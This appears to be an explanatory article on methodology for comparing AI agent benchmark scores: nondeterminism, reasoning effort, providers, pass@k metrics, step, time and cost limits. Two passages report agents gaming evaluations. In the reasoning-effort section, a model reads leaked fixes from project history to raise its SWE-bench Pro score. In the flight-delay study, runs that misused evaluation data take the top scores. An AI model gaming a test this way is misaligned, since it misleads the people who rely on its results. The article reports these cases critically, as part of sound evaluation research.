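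Each token a model generates becomes part of its input for the next step, so one different choice changes the probabilities of everything after it. In an agent, it can also change the next command and therefore what the model learns about the task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

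Runs have more chances to diverge on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports the most variation between runs on complex tasks that span several applications and the least on simple tasks in one application.

### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

Both Django runs used temperature zero. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits can still change slightly because computers round numbers. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

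Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why that order changes on a server. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different logits at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference is enough to change which one is selected.

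Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

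Changing the batch size doesn't always visibly change the output. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the output from a batch of eight differed from that of a single request at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as the single request.

Hardware can also change a model's score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size. At one point where two outputs diverged, one setup gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12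 setups, or almost three problems. The variation disappeared when they replaced the usual 16-bit numbers with 32-bit ones, which round less.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel computations. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, because the same calculation on the same hardware gives the same result every time. Both agree that rounding is the underlying cause.

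Testers who host a model themselves can get repeatable runs if they accept slower ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for its serving software, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. Testers of a closed model don't have this option, because its developer controls the servers.

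For many recent models, testers can't choose the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse results. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and returns an error for some values. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to model providers, ignores all three settings for Claude Opus 4.7.

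If a temperature setting is ignored instead of causing an error, the tester gets no warning and the results don't show it. A paper can therefore list "temperature 0" for every model even though some ran at their defaults.

### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two temperatures, zero and the value each model's makers recommend, and ran every configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, an author needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a real 2-point difference reliably, and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

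Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B in the researchers' own simple scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 to 1.2 at zero.

Lowering the temperature to zero greatly reduced one model's average. In the simple scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4 percent at zero. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 63.5 percent at 0.2 and 63.8 percent at zero, a difference well within chance. Anyone who reran DeepSWE-preview at temperature zero to make the result repeatable would report a baseline 11 points too low, and the score would still vary between runs.

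Tests of single answers can miss this effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four models on 1,094 knowledge questions, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points.

Some agent benchmarks give fairly stable scores when rerun. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 over three full runs of each model. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but the order of the models did not change.

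Results on a single task are much less stable than averages over many tasks, where good and bad luck partly cancel out. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and measured the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran each of six pairings of model and scaffold 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. Comparisons of two pairings based on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

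### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort can change a score much more than a lucky run can. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight models at different effort settings with the same tasks, prompts and scaffold. Higher effort made agents take more steps and think longer at each one. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Agents also spent more of their time checking their work at higher effort.

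The table shows success rates in percent for six of the models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. All six ran in Terminus-2, with one attempt per task at each setting.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | – |
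| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | – | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | – | 69.7 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | – | 37.1 |

Terra beats Luna at every setting they share, by 3.4 to 21.4 points. But a table that compared Luna's score at xhigh with Terra's score at low would put Luna ahead by 5.6 points. If Luna were an author's own model and Terra's score were copied from an earlier paper, the weaker model would appear to be the better one.

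Choosing each model's highest setting doesn't fully solve the problem. For Kimi K3, Google's rule of copying the score at the highest effort would select 73.0 percent, while OpenAI's rule of listing the best score at any effort would select 80.9 percent. The difference is only seven tasks, so it may be due to chance. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five new ones, and chance probably explains part of that drop too.

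Other benchmarks show a similar mix of gains and plateaus. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of building video games, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code on 47 tasks. The model completed 7 at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, raising effort from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models.

The same effort label can mean different things for different models. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the model's reasoning. *Argo-Bench* notes that Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high, and that Kimi K3 treats medium as high. Defaults also differ. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort, while Gemini 3.6 Flash defaults to medium, according to Google's *Developer's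 guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Running every model at its default settings therefore doesn't give them equal effort.

Higher effort can also increase a score by making an agent better at finding leaked answers. In the original containers of SWE-bench Pro, where the project history includes the fix, GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1 percent at both settings. They used only 44 tasks, with one attempt each, so they could have missed a moderate real benefit from higher effort. But at their highest effort, all eight models scored lower after the leak was closed than before, which suggests that part of the apparent gain from effort on this benchmark came from copying.

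### The same model from different providers

Many companies serve the same open model, and its score can depend on which one a tester uses. For the article *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran five open models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each, and found that every model's score differed between providers. It also compared providers of GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers.

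Several faults caused the differences. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and some returned empty or incomplete answers. Others allowed shorter outputs than they advertised, which cut off a model's reasoning. A few answers took longer than the ten-minute limit or repeated the same text until they ran out of space. When requests for gpt-oss-120b went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, the effort setting did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

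Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its standard effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so scores from earlier runs of these models through OpenRouter may be labeled with an effort level that had no effect.

Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. This rule makes the differences larger than a careful tester would report, and Epoch AI doesn't use it for its published scores. But a tester who missed the errors would get the same distorted results. Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so the risk is highest just after a release, when many authors are preparing their tables.

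Failed calls affect agents more than models that answer single questions. If one call in a thousand fails and the scaffold doesn't retry it, an agent that makes 200 calls per task will lose about 18 percent of its attempts. Artificial Analysis retries failed calls up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent failures.

The programming interface can affect scores even when the provider is the same. Epoch AI cites a report by OpenAI that its newer Responses interface improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3 percent. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the common Chat Completions format. Services that combine many providers behind one interface add another layer of software, which can introduce bugs.

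Epoch AI found that four public programs for running GPQA Diamond use different prompts and have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. When it varied the prompt and temperature for a gpt-oss model, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that chance could explain on 198 questions. The scaffold affected scores more than any other part of the setup. The agent's environment usually mattered little unless it was broken or let agents cheat, though technical problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. On benchmarks where a second model grades the answers or plays the user, the choice of that model can change scores considerably.

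Of the ways that model access can affect scores, Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the most important. Scores can differ between providers because of their hardware, their serving software or bugs in it. Even the way a provider splits a model across several graphics processors has a small but measurable effect. Many of these factors seem harmless alone, but together they can produce a score far from the developer's. Testers could check other providers against the developer's own service, but those with private questions may avoid it because other services offer better data security.

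### Scores from several attempts

Testers can combine the results of repeated attempts into several metrics. The table shows how to estimate each metric for a task when an agent makes n independent attempts and c of them succeed. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all tasks.

| Metric | The agent gets credit if | Estimate from n attempts with c successes |
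|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt succeeds | c / n |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |
| Majority vote of k | The right answer gets more than half of k votes | Sum of C(c, i) × C(n−c, k−i) / C(n, k) over every i above k/2 |
| Best-of-k with a selector | The attempt that the selector picks is right | Share of all groups of k attempts in which the selector picks a success |

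Bjarnason and colleagues give unbiased formulas for pass@k and pass^k, meaning that the estimates are right on average over many repetitions. For example, five attempts with three successes form ten possible pairs. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90 percent. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30 percent. A simpler calculation uses the success rate of 0.6 and gives 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent for pass@2 and 0.6² = 36 percent for pass^2. It is biased because it allows the same attempt to count twice in a pair.

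Majority voting suits questions with short answers better than programming tasks, since two correct programs are rarely identical. Best-of-k (often written best-of-n) works for any output but depends on the selector, which could be a set of tests, a second model or the agent itself. A selector that always recognizes a success makes the score equal to pass@k, while one that chooses at random makes it equal to pass@1.

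Two hypothetical agents illustrate how much these metrics can differ. Agent A always solves the same 60 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 60 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Calculation for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.6 |
| pass@4 | 60.0% | 97.4% | 1 − 0.4⁴ |
| pass^4 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 0.6⁴ |
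| Majority vote of 3 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 |

If an author copied B's pass@4 into a column of pass@1 scores, B would appear to lead A by 37 points, and if they copied its pass^4, B would appear to trail by 47. Neither number can be converted into the other metrics without per-task results, because the average alone doesn't show whether an agent is like A or B.

Real agents fall between the two. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88 percent and its pass^5 below 1 percent. Devstral-2 was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent.

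A selector can bring a real gain. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task, rejecting attempts that broke the rules and then keeping the best of three raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt. This filtering was essential because the ten runs, out of 312, that misused the evaluation data included the seven highest scores.

Zeng and colleagues' headline score of about 99 percent on ARC-AGI-3 includes their reruns of low-scoring games, while ARC Prize's scores for other systems come from single runs. The two groups also used different games and scaffolds, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the reruns added.

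Sun and colleagues measured the effect of a similar rule on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An agent started at its lowest reasoning effort, and if the benchmark's tests rejected its work, it tried again at its highest. Compared with a single attempt at the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and Kimi K3's from 73.0 to 84.3 percent. Sol leads by 10.0 points when neither agent retries and by 4.3 when both do. A table that compared Kimi's score with retries to Sol's score without them would put Kimi ahead by 1.3 points.

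Retries of this kind use the grader's verdict, so the result is a form of pass@2. Users get the same benefit only if they have a reliable check of their own, and they must pay for the extra attempts.

Some leaderboards use different metrics for different tests. Artificial Analysis reports pass@1 for Terminal-Bench 4.0, averaged over three attempts per task, but pass^5 for its data-analysis benchmark AA-AnalystAgent. A pass^5 score copied from AA-AnalystAgent would make an agent look much weaker beside another tester's pass@1 score.

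### What a copied score must state

To be usable in a mixed table, a copied score needs the following details:

- The number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them, including any retries, votes or selector.
- The reasoning effort, and whether the score is the best of several settings.
- The temperature and other sampling settings, or a statement that the provider's defaults applied.
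- The provider, the interface and the date of the run.
- The number of complete runs and how much their scores varied.

The attempt rule matters most, because without it readers can't tell from a table whether a score is pass@1 or pass@4. An unknown effort level is nearly as serious for models like GPT-5.6 Luna, whose score changed by more than 20 points between low and xhigh. A missing temperature matters less for models that don't let testers change it, but for an open model like DeepSWE-preview it can hide an 11-point difference.

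## Limits on steps, time, tokens and money

A score also depends on when the tester stops the agent. A stuck agent can keep trying and spending money, so testers cap the number of steps, the time, the tokens or the cost. A run that reaches the cap usually counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to a solution. On benchmarks that grade whatever state the agent leaves behind, a stopped run can still pass.

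### How a score depends on the limit

Let S(L) be the average chance that an agent solves a task within L steps. For n tasks,

S(L) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(Tᵢ ≤ L)

Here Tᵢ is the number of steps the agent takes to finish task i correctly, or infinity if it never does. S(L) never falls as L grows, but it can rise at different rates for different agents, so their ranking can change with L.

Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of the tasks within 30 steps and 60 percent within 100. Agent B solves 55 percent within 30 steps and 57 percent within 100.

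| Limit for A | Limit for B | A | B | Leader | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 30 steps | 50 | 55 | B | 5 |
| 100 steps | 100 steps | 60 | 57 | A | 3 |
| 100 steps | 30 steps | 60 | 55 | A | 5 |
| 30 steps | 100 steps | 50 | 57 | B | 7 |

The first two rows are both fair comparisons, but they have different winners because B works faster and A does better on long tasks. The last two rows show what a mixed table would report if its author ran one agent and copied the other's score from a test with a different step limit. Both rows exaggerate the lead of the agent that was allowed more steps.

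*OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the AI company Yutori's copy of the official results for this desktop benchmark, lists the step limit for every entry. Some systems have entries at several limits.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B (September 2025) | 46.9 | 48.0 | – |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
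| Jedi-7B with o3 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |

AutoGLM leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.0 points at 15 steps and trails it by 10.1 at 50. AutoGLM could also act by running code, which may have let it do more in each step. But the order of Agent S2.5 and Jedi-7B also reverses between 15 and 50 steps, and both use OpenAI's o3 and neither could run code. Most entries come from a single run of about 360 tasks, so the smaller leads could be due to chance, as could Claude Sonnet 4's lower score at 100 steps. Chance is unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 15.2 points between 15 and 50 steps while AutoGLM gained only 1.1.

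Even when systems rank in the same order under every limit, comparing scores from different limits can put the wrong system first. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages and cultures, reran three models under five different limits.

| Cap | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 38.4 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| 20 steps | 47.1 | 36.2 | 31.5 |
| 30 steps | 49.2 | 38.6 | 34.6 |
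| 40 steps | 49.6 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| 50 steps | 49.5 | 39.5 | 36.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-4o by at least 10 points when both have the same step limit. But GPT-4o with a 50-step limit scores 1.1 points higher than Gemini with a 10-step limit.

All three curves are nearly flat after 30 steps, because agents still working by then mostly repeated inspections and made unhelpful edits. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks, found the same pattern at a smaller scale. Success rose when the cap went from 5 to 10 tool calls, but hardly at all from 10 to 15. Scores therefore differ much less between two generous limits than between a tight limit and a generous one. Where the curve flattens depends on the benchmark. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents work on 3D scenes, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between 10 and 150 steps, and the ranking of the systems changed.

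Rerunning a benchmark at every limit is expensive, but a tester can estimate the score at each limit from the logs of finished runs. *OfficeTown* (2026) gives each run a score of zero at any limit below the turn on which it ended, and its final score at any higher limit. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. Some scaffolds tell the agent its limit, which may lead it to hurry or skip checks. For example, the scaffold in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) shows the model its remaining budget before each call.

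### Limits in current use

The major agent benchmarks limit different things, and on some, such as SWE-bench Verified, each tester chooses the limit. For its own comparison of language models, SWE-bench runs every model with one configuration of mini-SWE-agent, but its full leaderboard accepts many other kinds of system. EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic* documents a third-party version of the mini-SWE-agent setup, with a default limit of 250 steps. For GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) names its scaffold, Open Deep Research, but gives no limit in the main text. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the longer successor to OSWorld, uses three limits.

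| Benchmark | Limit per task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 15, 50 or 100 steps in most entries | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 150, 300 or 500 steps | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 8 hours | Terminal-Bench |
| SWE-bench Verified | 250 steps and 60 seconds per command, in one third-party setup | EvalScope |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50 turns, or 100 minutes in the rerun by CAIS | Deng and colleagues; CAIS |
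| GAIA | None in the paper's main text | Kapoor and colleagues |

Testers have largely settled on a limit of 100 steps for OSWorld-Verified. Yutori lists that limit for every model dated April 2026 or later that ran without extra tools. Older scores often come from shorter runs, so an author who copies one next to a new result may be comparing 15 or 50 steps with 100.

Two testers can also count steps differently. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 is limited to 100 mouse and keyboard actions. Looking at the screen, reading files and running shell commands don't count toward the limit, so the agent can do much of its work without using any steps. According to the paper, the leaderboard counts steps the same way for other agentic frameworks. But a plain model that works only through the screen uses a step for nearly everything it does.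 The paper copies its competitors' scores from the leaderboard without rerunning them, so a 100-step limit may allow very different amounts of work for the systems it compares.

### Time limits, hardware and the speed of the model

A time limit is harder to reproduce than a step limit because the number of steps that fit into it depends on how quickly the model responds and the tools run, which varies with the equipment. With a limit of 50 minutes and 30 seconds per step, an agent can take 100 steps. If the model's service is busy and each step takes 100 seconds, the agent can take only 30. Agent A in the example above would score 60 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, with the same model, scaffold and time limit.

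The tester's machine also affects how much an agent can do within a time limit. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 spent 30 to 58 percent of its working time testing, building and checking code, depending on the scaffold. A faster processor would shorten that part of the run and leave more time for the rest.

Scaffolds can add time limits of their own. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on one model server and stopped every run at the same total time, but mini-SWE-agent also had a limit of 120 seconds per command. By contrast, the scaffold Pi has no limit for a single command. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents chains of coding requests, four of Pi's chains stalled in one command for more than two hours, and the testers closed them and counted them as failures. The testers had also wanted to cap each agent's total tool time, but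 they could not enforce that inside the scaffolds and used a limit per call instead.

Memory limits can end a run early, just as time limits can. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. In Anthropic's runs, up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

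To measure the effect of resource limits, Anthropic ran the benchmark in six configurations with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest configuration enforced the recommended resource amounts exactly, and the loosest had no cap.

| Resources | Tasks with infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
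| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose faster than the error rate fell, because agents could use approaches that had been impossible with fewer resources. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and are not affected.

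A tight limit therefore favors models that happen to use few resources. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with several of its own models, but did not test other companies' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points, measured on 227 tasks with ten attempts each.

These experiments varied computing resources, not time. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its model service slows down when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, while outside testers have to share the public service. When the time limit is tight, a developer's reported score may therefore be higher than the score from an outside rerun, even if everything else is the same.

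Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match. That threshold is a judgment based on one company's experiments, but Terminal-Bench has adopted the underlying method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed and then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Leading models rarely or never reach the resulting eight-hour limit, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did.

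### Small context windows and the choice of scaffold

A context window is also a limit if the scaffold ends the run when the window fills up. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis compared two configurations of one scaffold that differed mainly in how they handled this limit. The control configuration sent the model the whole conversation at every step and stopped when the conversation no longer fit. The other configuration shortened old tool results as the window filled, told the model to try something else when it repeated a failing action, and corrected a few predictable problems with commands.

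Both configurations ran the model Qwen3.6-35B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 480 seconds per attempt. Lewis repeated the comparison with three window sizes.

| Context window in tokens | Tasks solved, control | Tasks solved, shortened history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +29 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +11 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −1 |

In the smallest window, the model solved 25 percent of the tasks with one scaffold configuration and 43 percent with the other. The difference fell just short of statistical significance in the middle window and was not measurable in the largest. Three other models also solved more tasks with the shortened history in the smallest window. Devstral, for example, went from 22 to 53. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.6 went from solving 31 of 316 tasks to solving 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens, but the two configurations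 were again about equal in the largest window.

The time limit was the same in every row, so it can't explain why the gap shrank. It also seems to have had little direct effect in the smallest window, where the control worked for a total of 1.3 hours and the other configuration for 4.6 hours, or about 28 and 98 seconds per task. Most runs were far below the 480-second limit. The time limit did affect which tasks counted, because Lewis began with 187 and kept the 169 that produced a result in both configurations within the limit. Lewis proposes an experiment that varies only the time to show how the two limits interact.

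Each configuration made only one attempt per task, and Lewis ran the three window sizes one after another, so other changes could have contributed to the trend across rows. The models were also small enough to run locally. Still, the results suggest checking whether either test came close to filling the context window when a score is copied. If one did, a difference in how the scaffolds shorten the history could explain a gap of 17 points; otherwise, that difference probably matters little.

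In the smallest window, the configuration with the shortened history solved more tasks than the control, but it kept working after the control had stopped and made about twice as many model calls. It read 80.7 million input tokens, or 1.12 million per solved task, while the control read 37.8 million, or 0.88 million per solved task. The configuration with the higher score was therefore less efficient by this measure.

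### Cost caps and cost per solved task

Money is the limit users care about most, and it can cover steps, tokens and reasoning effort at once. The demand that agent benchmarks control for cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The paper argues that a developer can often raise an agent's accuracy just by calling the model more times, for example by choosing the best of several attempts. In a ranking by accuracy alone, this extra spending looks like a better design.

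The simplest control is a cap on each task. For example, Princeton NLP's early documentation for the scaffold SWE-agent includes a command that runs SWE-bench with a limit of $2.00 per task. If an agent reaches the limit, the run ends.

Because models have different prices, the same dollar cap allows them very different amounts of work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, converts budgets of $1 to $50 into tokens for each model, assuming that 90 percent are input and 10 percent are output. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues used in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, or $21 per million for the same mix. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, or about $2.13. A dollar therefore bought about 48,000 tokens from Opus 4.1 and 470,000 from GPT-5. A cap of a few dollars could stop Opus 4.1 on tasks that GPT-5 had ample budget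 to finish.

A tester can also let the agents finish and report what they spent. The cost per solved task is

cost per solved task = mean cost per task / success rate

An agent's mean cost per solution includes the money spent on failures. If one agent costs $0.50 per task attempted and solves 40 percent, each solution costs $1.25. If another costs $1.00 per task attempted and solves 60 percent, each solution costs about $1.67. Over 100 tasks, the second agent solves 20 more and costs $50 more, so the additional solutions cost $2.50 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a solution is worth to the user, which the benchmark can't determine.

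Failed runs often cost more than successful ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run with the same model and scaffold, because agents that could not find a solution kept going. Raising a limit can therefore increase costs substantially while adding few solutions. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark about conflicts between agents that use computers, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 3.0 percent of the time with a cap of 20 steps and 13.0 percent with a cap of 40. At the higher cap, the cost was $8.69 per solved task, which implies a mean of about $1.13 per attempted task.

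Errors in a benchmark also distort this measure. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 28.8 percent of the tokens counted as spent on failures in those tasks had gone to work that proved solvable in the repaired version.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

A tester can plot each agent's accuracy against its cost instead of combining the two in one number. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Someone who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to use an agent off the frontier.

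Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version, the convex hull, which takes into account that a user can divide tasks between two agents. If a user sends a random share p of the tasks to agent X and the rest to agent Y, the expected results are

cost = p × cost(X) + (1 − p) × cost(Y)

accuracy = p × accuracy(X) + (1 − p) × accuracy(Y)

If tasks are split at random between two agents, the expected cost and accuracy lie on the straight line between them. Suppose X costs $0.10 per task and solves 20 percent, Y costs $0.50 and solves 40 percent, and Z costs $0.30 and solves 28 percent. Z is on the ordinary Pareto frontier because X is less accurate and Y is more expensive. But sending half the tasks to X and half to Y also costs $0.30 per task on average and solves 30 percent, so Z is below the convex hull. Kapoor and colleagues also include the point with zero cost and zero accuracy, since anyone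 can choose not to use an agent.

The frontier is only as reliable as the scores and costs used to draw it. When a copied score comes without a cost, as it often does, the agent can't be placed on the plot.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because few published results allowed such comparisons. Researchers had previously tested four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks. Kapoor's team wrote software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, records every model call and calculates the cost. They completed 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per run. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service.

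The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on each benchmark's frontier.

| Model | Benchmarks on which it was on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 4 of 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort) | 1 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 8 |
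| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did well by this measure largely because it cost only $0.10 per million input tokens. A model is on the frontier if nothing else in the test offered more accuracy for the same money, so it may still be too inaccurate to be useful. The saving was clearer on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, where o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30 percent but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

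Higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons with the same model, scaffold and benchmark, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The models were from 2025, and many of the comparisons covered few tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains from effort that newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna have shown.

The project also compared specialized scaffolds with a general one that Kapoor and colleagues had written for several benchmarks. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, so someone with a small budget might still prefer it.

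The largest cost gap that the paper attributes to scaffolds is less informative because the model changed along with the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, GPT-5 in the scaffold SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two models have different prices, so the ninefold gap doesn't show how much the scaffold alone contributed. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, so testing them all in one scaffold would have favored one company.

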